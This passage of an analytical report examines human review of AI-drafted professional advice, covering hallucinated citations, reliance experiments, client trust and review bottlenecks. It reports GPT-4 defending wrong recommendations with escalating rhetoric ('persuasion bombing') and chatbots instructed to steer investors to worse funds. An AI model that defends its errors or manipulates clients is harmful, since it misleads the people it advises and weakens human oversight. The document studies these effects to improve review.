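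Deloitte's review should have confirmed that each source existed and supported the claim attached to it. None of the firm's quoted statements explains why it did not, but Rudge's account suggests a reason. He noticed the first error at once because he knew the professor named as the author of a book, and the title was outside her field. A reviewer without that knowledge would have seen a plausible title by a real professor, and would have had to look up each work in the reference list to catch such errors. The list had 141 works, of which only 127 remained in the corrected version, according to Jacobs, in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*. Deloitte disclosed its use of AI only in that corrected version, so the officials who received the original had no particular reason to check the sources more closely.

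A year later, Western Australia found similar faults in a A$166,000 Deloitte report on merging three universities. In one scenario the report listed costs of A$514 million and A$145 million but gave the total as A$399 million instead of A$659 million, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors*. Deloitte had disclosed that it used generative AI to gather research, summarise and proofread. Nobody has shown that AI produced the wrong totals, but checking the addition would have caught them. Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* reports that the state suspended the firm from most government contracts for three months.

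Lawyers have a simpler check to make, because they can use a legal database to find out in a minute or two whether a cited case exists. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts that he ran the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. He then filed two more documents with false citations, one of them when the court demanded an explanation. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case, and in October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the problem.

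Keckley (2026) reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that a local lawyer in Delaware told the court he had received, at the last minute, a brief with invented authorities. If he had no time to read it properly, his review was only nominal. He took responsibility for the errors, and the judge found that he had broken professional rules but fined only the other two lawyers. Large firms also miss errors. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, apologised to a court in April 2026 for a filing that repeatedly misquoted the bankruptcy code, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*.

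These cases are a biased sample, because opponents, judges and academics look up citations and find the invented ones, whereas nobody checks the family's £340,000 until the mother dies.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If anchoring is part of the problem, advisers could write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI programs that search for security flaws, summarises earlier research in which this step reduced over-reliance. The bankers at the German savings bank did this, and their final recommendations still agreed with the AI's in 70% of cases.

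Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians each answer 16 questions alone. For each question, the physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

But the study's counts imply that the AI would have done better alone. Its answers were right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. If we treat the AI's answer as the draft and the physician's final answer as the reviewed version, the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, a catch rate of about 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, a wrong-override rate of about 10%. At those rates, review improves accuracy only if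 the AI is wrong in more than about 24% of cases, and this one was wrong in 12.5%.

Every physician answered first, so the study can't show whether this order was better than starting from the AI's answer. It does suggest a drawback, because in 61 of the 171 cases where a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician did not adopt the correct answer. People who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it, in which case answering first raises the wrong-override rate as well as the catch rate. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The order may therefore matter less than anchoring theory implies.

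The source of the broker's own estimate matters more. If he works from the software's meeting note, he will also subtract the £160,000 and arrive at £340,000, and the matching figures will reassure him. He needs to work from the recording or his own memory of the meeting. That takes time, and a firm that requires it on every case loses much of the benefit it bought the software for.

### Links to sources

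A tool can link each statement to its source, so that the adviser can check where a figure came from. These links would have exposed the invented cases in the *Flycatcher* brief if the lawyer had followed them.

Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each cited source supported the AI's answer. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported the answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, against 65.8% when they did not. Where physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they were also more likely to adopt its answer if they saw a supporting source (93 of 121 cases) than if they did not (17 of 50).

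When the AI was wrong, sources that seemed to support it misled physicians. Those who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random. The questions on which a wrong answer looked well supported may have been the hardest. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have read its source more generously, although they were told to judge the two separately. We would still expect this result, because a genuine but irrelevant source is more persuasive than no source.

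Links also help only with checking what the draft contains. The broker can click on £160,000, find the passage in the recording where the mother mentions her employer's cover, and confirm that the figure is correct. But nothing in the letter links to her remark about working for herself. A firm could have the software list every client remark about work, health and family that it left out of the letter, so the broker can check for omissions. I know of no experiment on such a list.

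### Confidence flags

Reviewing just the flagged letters helps only if the flags mark the ones with mistakes, which they can do well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI model was wrong on 76 of 122 items on which it had low confidence. But people who saw the model's outputs on those items still adopted its wrong answers more often than not. One form of assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right (p = 0.006), while the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong was not statistically significant (p = 0.213).

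A flag can send the adviser to the right letter without helping him see what is wrong with it. If the flagged cases are also the difficult ones, the broker may catch a smaller share of their errors than the 60% he catches elsewhere, and selective review would then catch fewer errors than calculated. An obvious response is to withhold the AI's answer on flagged cases and let the adviser work them out from scratch.

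An uncertainty flag would not have helped the couple, because the software's sum followed correctly from its own notes.

### Explanations

Explaining an AI's reasoning may make reviewers more willing to agree with it without helping them find its errors. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington asked 228 experienced evaluators to judge entries to an innovation competition. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's pass-or-reject recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. According to a summary by the vendor Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the reasons made the recommendation more persuasive but did not make the evaluators' decisions more accurate. *AI Consilium* describes a similar result in medicine, where explanations increased physicians' agreement with the AI's diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors.

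However, HealthManagement's *llm reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment in which physicians who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its standard output, and about 12 points more accurate than those who had no AI.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research that may reconcile these results. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A broker can easily check "£500,000 needed, less £160,000 from the employer", and might then ask whether the employer's cover will last, but he has nothing to check in "This policy suits your circumstances and attitude to risk". A firm should therefore ask for explanations that give steps and inputs, without the general justification.

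Advisers who question the software can still be misled. Researchers logged 4,339 prompts, according to MIT Sloan, from Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem and tried to validate its output. When a consultant challenged a recommendation, the model's replies first added statistics and other material to support it, then became more emotional in tone after further challenges. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Accounts of the study's size differ: *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants, and *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them* (Ferrazzi and Smith) gives 72. The participants were professional advisers doing the kind of work they are paid for, which makes the study closer to an advice firm than any of the medical ones. GPT-4 is an older model, and newer ones may concede mistakes more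 readily or, just as unhelpfully, concede points on which they were right.

A reviewer could instead ask for the best argument on each side. *Confirmation bias* tested this with 192 people recruited online, who answered difficult questions with the help of a model that was right 75% of the time. Seeing arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the paper's second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. These participants were not experts, and a broker would know better where to look.

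### Planted errors

A firm could put known errors into the review queue to measure how many its advisers catch. This would also make errors less rare, which should help keep the advisers alert.

No study appears to have tested this on advisers. The closest evidence comes from interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held with 12 regular AI users before their experiment. One recalled that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check things. It is unclear from the interviews whether such renewed care lasts. If it fades quickly, a firm that plants one error a month would learn something about its reviewers but would not improve their checking much.

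The planted errors would also have to resemble the ones that matter. If a firm plants wrong names and missing signatures, its brokers will get better at finding those. It should copy real omissions from old files, such as a planned job change, by deleting similar details from the notes but leaving them in the recording. It also needs a reliable way to stop a letter with a planted error from going out to a client when the broker misses it.

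### An independent second check

Two checks catch more than one if they miss different things. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a person who detects 80% of hazards and an AI that detects 60%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of hazards.

A second reviewer helps much more when his mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, but this is hard to achieve. Suppose a broker misses 40 of every 100 errors in his letters and passes them to a colleague with the same catch rate. If their mistakes are unrelated, 16 errors remain. But if the colleague reads the same letter and the same notes, he will tend to miss what the broker missed. If he overlooks 80% of those errors, 32 remain, and the firm has paid for a second review that caught only 8 more.

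The *Flycatcher* lawyer ran three further checks, and none caught the invented cases. We don't know which programs he used, but he never brought in a person or a legal database. Opposing lawyers are a far more independent check because they want to find mistakes, but they are unreliable too. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that in *Dec v. Mullin* they missed two non-existent cases, and the court criticised them for it. In the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings, however, they noticed invented citations and told the other side, which then informed the court.

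*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) combines several of these remedies in a procedure for accountants. The accountant first records his own estimate, then sees the AI's output with linked sources and a statement of its uncertainty. Before he signs, he writes down how far he agrees, where his reasoning differs, and what evidence he consulted that the AI did not, or the reverse. The last question is the useful one for the broker, whose honest answer would be "nothing". Nobody has tested the procedure, and the paper acknowledges that a complete record may still be untrue. Under time pressure, accountants might well write their supposedly independent estimate after looking at the AI's.

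### An insurer's proposal

BareRock sells professional indemnity insurance, which covers successful client claims for bad advice. In an article for Financial Reporter, one of its staff, who used to manage file-checking teams, proposes that British advice firms use AI to check every file for completeness and structure, while people continue to check the advice itself in a sample of files. Firms have often sent 10% to 20% of cases to outside checkers. BareRock wants them to keep that volume but choose more of the advice most likely to go wrong, such as advice on new products, and fewer annual reviews and top-ups.

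The article distinguishes a compliant file, which has every document in place, from a suitable one, in which the client got the right advice. Software is good at checking compliance. On suitability, the article describes AI meeting notes that flagged a client as suicidal because he had half-joked about going to Dignitas, the Swiss assisted-dying organisation, rather than into care. The adviser had understood the joke immediately. The author also used to send the same samples to several outside consultancies without showing them his own team's findings, a practical way to learn whether two checkers miss the same things.

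A firm catches more errors if it samples the files most likely to contain them. Suppose it has 200 files with new advice, of which 10% are wrong, and 800 reviews and top-ups, of which 2% are wrong. Checkers look at 150 files and catch 60% of the errors in them. They catch about 3 of the 36 errors if they pick files at random, and 9 if they pick only files with new advice. Even then, 27 errors still reach clients, so the sample can't replace the adviser's own review.

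As an insurer, BareRock has a commercial interest in this advice. It pays the claims while the firms pay for the checking, so it gains from more human review than a firm might choose for itself. It already gives better terms to firms that can show regular independent review. Its interests match the clients' only where bad advice leads to a claim, and a family that is £160,000 underinsured but never finds out costs BareRock nothing. However, BareRock also sees which files go wrong, as few others do. In *Why low-cost AI still needs a human at the helm* (2026), John Netting of BareRock warns that no insurer will accept "AI checked it" as a defence.

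The proposal would give the couple a better chance than a random sample would, because theirs is new advice. Their file would pass the AI's check because it contains every document. A person who then picked it would catch the missing £160,000 only if the firm let them hear the recording or ring the clients.

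## Do clients trust and follow AI advice more when an adviser stands behind it?

Clients benefit from advice only if they act on it, and they may be more willing to act on an AI's recommendation if an adviser has endorsed it. This effect would be separate from any improvement the adviser makes to the advice.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect at the German savings bank whose bankers had reviewed the default model's advice. They knew of no earlier study of how customers respond when a person takes part in AI-based advice.

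### Ten loans and three labels

In October and November 2021, research assistants approached 137 customers who were visiting two of the bank's branches. For each of ten personal loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep. If the borrower repaid, the customer got the money back with interest. If the borrower defaulted, the customer lost all of it. Everyone received €10 for taking part, and at least one customer in ten also received the payoff from one of their decisions, picked at random, which gave customers a reason to choose carefully.

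The customers first decided on all ten loans without advice. They then saw a risk rating and a recommendation for each loan and decided again. The researchers randomly varied the stated source of the advice. Some customers read that it came from an AI, others that it came from a bank manager who had used an AI but always made the final decision, and others that it came from a bank manager, with no mention of AI. Both manager groups received the same advice, the version that the bankers had reviewed.

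Yang and colleagues excluded seven customers who had given the same answer for every loan. That left 130 people: 45 in the AI group, 42 who read about a banker with an AI, and 43 who read only about a banker.

The reviewed advice and the AI's advice gave different risk ratings on six of the ten loans, and different recommendations on two of those six. On the other four loans, customers in all groups read the same advice under different labels. Their final decisions matched that advice in 79.2% of cases when the label named a banker with an AI, and in 68.3% when it named the AI alone.

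Many of these customers had agreed with the advice before they saw it. On the same four loans, customers' first decisions matched the advice in 68.9% of cases in the AI group and 65.5% in the banker-with-AI group. So the AI's advice did not change how often customers agreed, while the same advice with a banker involved raised agreement by about 14 percentage points.

A regression on all ten loans estimated the banker's effect at 15.5 points, after controlling for each customer's first decision, age and attitude to risk and for the differences in the advice. The standard error of 4.6 points implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 25 points. The banker's involvement clearly mattered, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about 40 customers.

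The effect was 21.3 points for loans that the advice rated as more than moderately risky. For the safer loans it was 9.4 points and not statistically significant. The margins of error overlap, so the evidence that the effect differs between risky and safer loans is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect.

Customers followed the advice 5.4 points less often when they read that the banker had used an AI than when they read only about the banker, but the difference was not statistically significant (standard error 3.7 points). The true drop could be anything from zero to about 13 points. A firm that tells clients its brokers use AI may therefore lose some of their trust, but this experiment was too small to show how much.

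Yang and colleagues also conclude that the banker's involvement left customers better off, with final payoffs about 45% higher than in the AI group. That figure overstates the gain in money because it comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff, which gives far more weight to losing the whole €100 than an average in euros would. If 8 decisions in every 100 had changed from a total loss to an untouched €100, the regression would have given the same result, but customers would have gained about €8 per decision, roughly 7% of the average payoff of €111.

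The advice also did not raise customers' average payoff, which across all three groups was €115 on the first decisions and €111 on the final ones. It kept some people away from borrowers who defaulted, but everyone was also advised against a five-year loan at 18.25% that the borrower repaid and that would have turned €100 into €231. With only ten loans, one like that has a large effect on the average.

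### Why a banker's name might persuade

Yang and colleagues explain their result with a theory of persuasion that distinguishes between weighing a message's content and responding to cues around it, such as how comfortable the listener feels with its source. Customers followed the banker and AI together no more than the banker alone, which suggests they did not think the AI improved the banker's advice. The theory predicts that cues matter most when people are unsure, which fits the larger effect on risky loans.

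However, the labels differed in more than the name. Customers in the AI group read that the AI had identified 70% of the borrowers who defaulted in a test. Those who read about a banker also learned that his commission gave him no reason to mislead them, which might have raised trust by itself.

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment online in the summer of 2024 with 100 German speakers and analysed 87 of them. Everyone received the same advice on the same ten loans and read that it was right in about 70% of cases. Participants followed it 7.1 percentage points more often when a banker was involved (standard error 3.0). The effect remained in this stricter test, but it was less than half as large as in the bank.

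Before learning which adviser they had, participants expected an AI to be 69% accurate on average, a banker using an AI 76%, and a banker alone 65%. Allowing for these expectations barely changed the result. After the task, participants rated how competent the adviser was and how comfortable they felt relying on it. Among people who had been unsure of their first decisions, those with a banker felt more comfortable, and people who felt more comfortable followed the advice more. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker mainly reassures people and does not convince them that the advice is better.

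The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers tested whether uncertainty strengthened the banker's influence on five attitudes and found a statistically significant result for one. Averaged over all participants, the banker raised ratings of competence and comfort by about the same amount, and neither increase was significant. Participants also rated their comfort after making their decisions, so some may have felt comfortable because they had just followed the advice.

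Whichever explanation is right, customers responded to an on-screen statement that bankers had reviewed the loans. The statement was true, but customers would have seen the same one if the bankers had approved all 24 loans without looking at them.

### Human advisers in an automated investment service

Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied people who used an automated service from Vanguard, an American investment company, with their own savings between January 2014 and March 2018. An algorithm builds and manages each client's portfolio, while a human adviser explains the plan, helps with matters such as tax and inheritance, and stays in touch. *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors* (Rossi, 2023), a presentation of the same study, gives the sample as 54,744 clients, with an average age of 64 and average wealth of about $758,000.

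Vanguard assigned new clients to advisers based on the advisers' workloads, so the matching was largely random. The researchers ranked advisers by how many of their clients stayed with the service, excluding the client whose behaviour they were studying. They then compared clients of advisers above the median with clients of advisers below it.

| Adviser's record of keeping clients | Clients who left per month, after a month when the market did not fall | Clients who left per month, after a month when it fell |
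|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 0.37% | 0.51% |
| Above the median | 0.28% | 0.30% |

In calm markets, 4.4% of the weaker advisers' clients left each year, compared with 3.4% of the stronger advisers' clients. For a firm with 10,000 clients, the difference is about 100 clients a year. After a fall in the market, clients of the weaker advisers left noticeably more often, while clients of the stronger ones hardly reacted. Differences between advisers explained none of the differences in investment returns, so the stronger advisers kept more clients without earning them higher returns.

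To explain this, Greig and colleagues model a client who does not know how good the algorithm is. She begins by expecting it to add a return of m, and τ₀ measures how sure she is of that. She then sees an actual return y, and τᵧ measures how informative one such return is. She also bears a fixed psychological cost φ for dealing with an algorithm. In the simplest version of the model, apart from random error, she leaves when:

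φ ≥ m · τ₀/(τ₀ + τᵧ) + y · τᵧ/(τ₀ + τᵧ)

The right-hand side is her updated expectation, an average of what she believed and what she saw, weighted by how much she trusts each. She may leave because she dislikes dealing with an algorithm (φ is high), because she never expected much of it (m is low), or because she was so unsure that one bad return changed her mind (τ₀ is low). Her adviser can influence all of these, but not y.

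Clients of the stronger advisers reacted about 90% less to a falling market. In the model, this means their advisers had made them surer of the algorithm. To separate dislike from low expectations, Greig and colleagues looked at experienced clients, who had seen so many returns that their original expectations should hardly matter. Among them, the stronger advisers still reduced departures in calm markets by 21%, compared with 23% among all clients. They infer that clients' lasting discomfort with algorithms matters more than pessimism about how well the algorithms perform.

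Every client in this study had a human adviser, so the results show that some advisers reassure clients better than others, but not what would happen without an adviser. The clients had also chosen a service that includes one, and people content with software alone may have gone to a cheaper competitor. The researchers did not measure whether the clients who left were making a mistake. An adviser who keeps a nervous client invested through a market fall often helps her, but the same reassurance would also keep her in a bad service.

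### When the advice is wrong

The insurance broker example illustrates what greater trust could do. The software writes 1,000 letters, 100 of them wrong. Suppose that clients can't tell right letters from wrong ones, and that they follow 68% of letters from the software alone and 79% of those that carry the broker's name, roughly as at the savings bank. The table also uses the broker's earlier catch rate of 60% and wrong-override rate of 5%.

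| | Wrong letters sent | Clients who follow right advice | Clients who follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only advice | 100 | 612 | 68 |
| Nominal review | 100 | 711 | 79 |
| Genuine review | 85 | 723 | 67 |

If the broker signs without reading, 99 more clients follow right advice and 11 more follow wrong advice. Clients still gain overall unless following a wrong letter does more than nine times as much harm as following a right one does good. If the software were wrong in 30% of cases, that threshold would fall to 2.3 times. Trust is therefore valuable when the advice is good, and a firm with reliable software could reasonably pay for it. But most of the increase in clients following the advice comes from the signature alone.

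Genuine review does better, but it barely reduces the number of clients who follow wrong advice. The broker sends out 15 fewer wrong letters, but clients trust the remaining letters more, which cancels almost all of the benefit. To protect more clients from bad advice, he would have to catch a larger share of the errors.

This arithmetic assumes that an adviser's name makes clients follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. The cleanest comparison at the savings bank does not test this assumption, because the advice on the four loans with identical advice was always right. Yang and colleagues warn that a person's involvement may lead customers to rely too much on poor advice, but they inferred this from their explanation and did not measure it.

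### A chatbot against paid advisers

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Bayreuth that measured how people respond to bad advice. Its results also count against the idea that people prefer to listen to a person. The final sample included 2,300 investors, recruited online in April and May 2026. Each investor decided how much to pay into an index fund in each of six periods and then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units on every purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

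Because the index is the same, only the fees matter. Someone who pays in x units each period ends up with (x − 2) × 0.91 in fund A or (x − 6) × 0.97 in fund B, multiplied in both cases by the same growth. With 45 units, A is better (39.1 against 37.8), and with 100 units, B is better (91.2 against 89.2), whatever the market does. The two funds are equal at about 67 units. Most real advice has no such clear answer, but here the researchers could be certain whether an adviser was recommending the worse product.

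Some investors chose a fund without advice. Others exchanged messages with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, or with a person who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund. The researchers randomly picked which fund each adviser should promote. When they asked the chatbot neutrally, it identified the better fund in 99% of tests, so its bad advice came from its instructions. In one version, the researchers presented the chatbot as a service of the investor's bank.

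Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. With advice, the shares were:

| Adviser | When the adviser promoted the better fund | When the adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-reported financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |

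Many people followed bad advice from human advisers. This supports the assumption behind the broker's calculation, although the advisers were arguing for a product rather than reviewing an AI's work.

The bank's chatbot moved investors further than the lay advisers, by 9.9 points towards the better fund and 13.6 points towards the worse one. Its advantage over professional financial advisers is much less certain. The two chatbots together outperformed the professionals by 6.4 points when promoting the better fund (significant only at the 10% level) and by 3.6 points when promoting the worse one (not statistically significant). Only 200 investors talked to a professional. Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2025 working paper by Christoph Merkle, which found that people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

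Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that someone would earn a bonus if they made a particular choice, but not which one. They still followed the chatbot as much as investors who had no such warning. Among investors for whom fund B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted fund A.

Investors with the neutral chatbot also seemed largely content, rating their satisfaction on a five-point scale at 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

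Greubel and colleagues examined the conversations to explain the gap in results. Most investors sent only one or two messages, and people and chatbots both argued mainly from the fees. When GPT-5 mini rated the transcripts for persuasiveness, the chatbots scored 6.2 out of 9 on average and the people 4.7, and this difference accounted for much of the gap. A model may rate text in its own style more highly, but the researchers found a similar pattern when Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, did the rating. The scores correlate with success, but this does not prove that better arguments caused it.

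The savings-bank and Bayreuth results are compatible because the two experiments varied different things. At the savings bank, customers read the same short recommendation under different names, so the name caused the difference in their responses. In Bayreuth, the chatbot and the people wrote their own messages, so the chatbot could have done better because of its arguments, even if investors would have preferred a person. The savings-bank customers had also read that the banker had no reason to mislead them, while the Bayreuth investors knew that their human adviser was on a bonus. An adviser's commission may reduce the trust that his name would otherwise earn. Many people also became used to asking chatbots for advice in the years between the experiments.

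Neither study included advice that a chatbot wrote and a person checked and sent under his own name, as the broker does with his letters. Such a letter might persuade people more than the chatbot's fluent arguments or the reassurance of a familiar name would alone. If so, the quality of the broker's check matters more than it did when he wrote his own letters.

Since disclosure did not make investors more careful, Greubel and colleagues propose checking the advice itself. If two available products offer the same benefits and one never pays less than the other, the firm should recommend the other only if it records a reason specific to the client. Software could apply this rule to life insurance when two policies differ only in price. The rule would not have helped the couple, whose policy was for the wrong amount.

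### Embarrassing details

Clients sometimes prefer to have no person involved. *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* (Vereckey) describes three experiments by Eric So of MIT with Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago. Most participants preferred a human adviser to an AI described as similarly competent, and were willing to pay more for the human. The preference reversed when they would have had to reveal something embarrassing.

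In one experiment, 965 people imagined having a large credit card debt with either an unavoidable cause, such as medical bills, or an embarrassing one, such as frivolous spending. Most wanted to explain the debt to a person unless the cause was embarrassing. Another experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the advisers appeared. People chose the AI when the problem was embarrassing enough or the AI seemed competent enough.

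In the remaining experiment, participants described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own, and the researchers paid them more for disclosing more. Participants justified their behaviour 33% of the time when writing to a human adviser and 15% of the time when writing to an AI. This is the most realistic of the three results because people wrote about real problems. But it shows how often they defended themselves, and Vereckey reports no figures on whether they also told the AI more.

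If clients disclosed more to an AI than to a human adviser, that could affect the quality of advice. Suppose the father of the two children owes £30,000 from online gambling and his wife does not know. The family would need more cover on his life. He is unlikely to mention the debt in a joint meeting with the broker, but he might type it into a private chat. The same goes for smoking, drinking and mental illness, which affect the price of life insurance and clients have reason to play down.

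Adviser review could remove this advantage. According to So, who spoke to Vereckey, a client who fears that a person will eventually read what he tells the AI loses the benefit of not being judged. But the broker can't check the sum insured without knowing about the debt. If the firm promises privacy, it gives up part of the check, and if it tells clients that the broker will read everything, they may be less candid. One option, suggested by So, is to let clients choose whether to share sensitive information with a person or an AI. For those who choose the AI, the broker could perhaps see the size of the debt but not its cause, since he needs only the size for the calculation.

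### Surveys of attitudes

Greubel and colleagues cite a survey of 836 British retail investors that the polling firm Opinium published in July 2026. In it, 54% of respondents said they had used AI to get information about investments, but only 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

What people say about AI advice may not predict whether they follow it. In the savings-bank study's online experiment, participants expected a banker working alone to be less accurate than an AI. Yet the bank's customers followed advice attributed to a banker at least as readily as advice from a banker with an AI, and more readily than advice from the AI. The two groups were different people, studied three years apart, but expected accuracy alone would have predicted the opposite. The Bayreuth researchers expected investors to be warier of a chatbot that belonged to a bank with something to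 gain, but the investors were not.

A general survey question also groups together very different situations. Someone who says she would rather see a human adviser may be thinking of her pension, but turn to a chatbot about her debts. When she answers, she does not have to pay the adviser's fee or wait a week for an appointment, and she has no fluent AI recommendation in front of her. A survey of people who already invest also leaves out those who never saw an adviser because they could not afford one, and they may be the most likely to use AI-only advice.

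## When does adviser review become a bottleneck, and can it be limited to risky cases?

An adviser's name can reassure a client only once the advice arrives, and careful review delays it. Suppose one broker reviews every letter that his firm's software drafts. Each review takes him 30 minutes, about the length of the meeting recording, so he can review 16 letters in an eight-hour day. If he receives 15 a day, the average letter will take a full working day to clear review, even though he has half an hour of spare capacity each day.

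### How the queue grows

Letters wait because the broker's workload is uneven. Some days bring 20 letters and others 10, and one letter takes ten minutes while another takes two hours. Letters pile up when a busy morning coincides with a difficult case, and the broker can't save idle time from a quiet morning for later. The closer he is to full capacity, the fewer quiet spells he has to clear the backlog.

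The simplest queueing model assumes that letters arrive at random, averaging λ a day, and that review times also vary randomly, so that the broker can review μ a day on average. A letter then spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) days with him, including the review. For this broker, μ is 16.

| Letters a day | Share of his day spent reviewing | Average time per letter, including waiting | Average number of letters with him |
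|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 1 hour | 1 |
| 12 | 75% | 2 hours | 3 |
| 14 | 88% | 4 hours | 7 |
| 15 | 94% | 8 hours | 15 |
| 16 or more | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

At 18 letters a day, the backlog grows by two a day, and after 40 working days it amounts to a week's work.

Work at real firms is usually more regular than this, because they book appointments in advance. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, the average time from a letter's arrival to the end of its review would be about 4 hours instead of 8 at 15 letters a day, but the wait would still rise steeply near full capacity. However, a broker who also meets clients has less than eight hours a day for reviewing.

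Review is faster when reviewers share the work. If two brokers each receive 15 letters a day and keep separate piles, a letter takes 8 hours to get through review. If they draw from a common pile, it takes about 4 hours, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. *SARC* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, applies the same queueing model to cases that software refers to a team of reviewers. It argues that a firm can't decide which cases to refer without also deciding how many reviewers to employ, and calls having a human in the loop "a measurable property of the queueing system".

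### Faster drafting moves the delay to review

Suppose three advisers draft letters for a broker to review. Each letter takes two hours to draft, so they send him 12 a day, and he returns each one after an average of 2 hours. New software cuts drafting to 100 minutes. The advisers now send him 14.4 letters a day, and his average turnaround rises to 5 hours. Each letter therefore takes 2 hours and 40 minutes longer to finish on average, even though drafting is 20 minutes faster. If the software cut drafting to 90 minutes, he would receive 16 letters a day and never catch up.

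Adviser review becomes a bottleneck only when a firm has more clients waiting and uses faster drafting to take them on without adding reviewers. If the firm has only 12 clients a day, its advisers gain free time, which they could spend reviewing each other's files.

No published study seems to have followed how review becomes a bottleneck inside an advice firm, but there is good evidence from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year.

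The company met its target after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. He and colleagues also compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 3% less time to prepare, waited about 15% longer for a reviewer to start, and spent about 20% longer in review.

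The company coped mainly by reviewing less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Careful review stayed slower than before the surge. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a reviewer's comment took more than about 63 hours to complete before the surge, more than 114 at the peak, and more than 73 in 2026.

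### How overload makes review nominal

A broker with 24 letters to review a day and time for 16 can sign eight without reading them, or spend 20 minutes on each instead of 30. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this choice. Every minute he spends on one letter delays all the letters behind it, so in the model a longer queue raises the threshold for reviewing a draft, and more drafts go out unchecked. The threshold falls when errors do more harm or when review is better at finding them.

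Reviewers at the software company behaved much like this. The share of pull requests that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may read carefully before approving without comment, so the extra reviews were not necessarily nominal.

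*Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners that supports the same conclusion. Examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Their work is closer to an adviser's review than programming is, since they too read a persuasive document and decide whether to approve it.

A firm may not notice that its reviewers have stopped reading every letter, because it sees only the errors they find. Suppose that 10% of letters are wrong and a broker catches 60% of the wrong letters he reads. If he receives 16 letters a day and reads them all, he corrects 96 in 100 days and 64 wrong letters reach clients. If he receives 24 a day and still reads only 16, he corrects the same 96, but 144 wrong letters reach clients. The firm sees 96 corrections in both cases, although the share of wrong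 letters caught has fallen from 60% to 40%.

Code quality did not visibly decline as the software company produced more code. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and they were not especially likely to follow AI-written changes with repairs. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss many defects.

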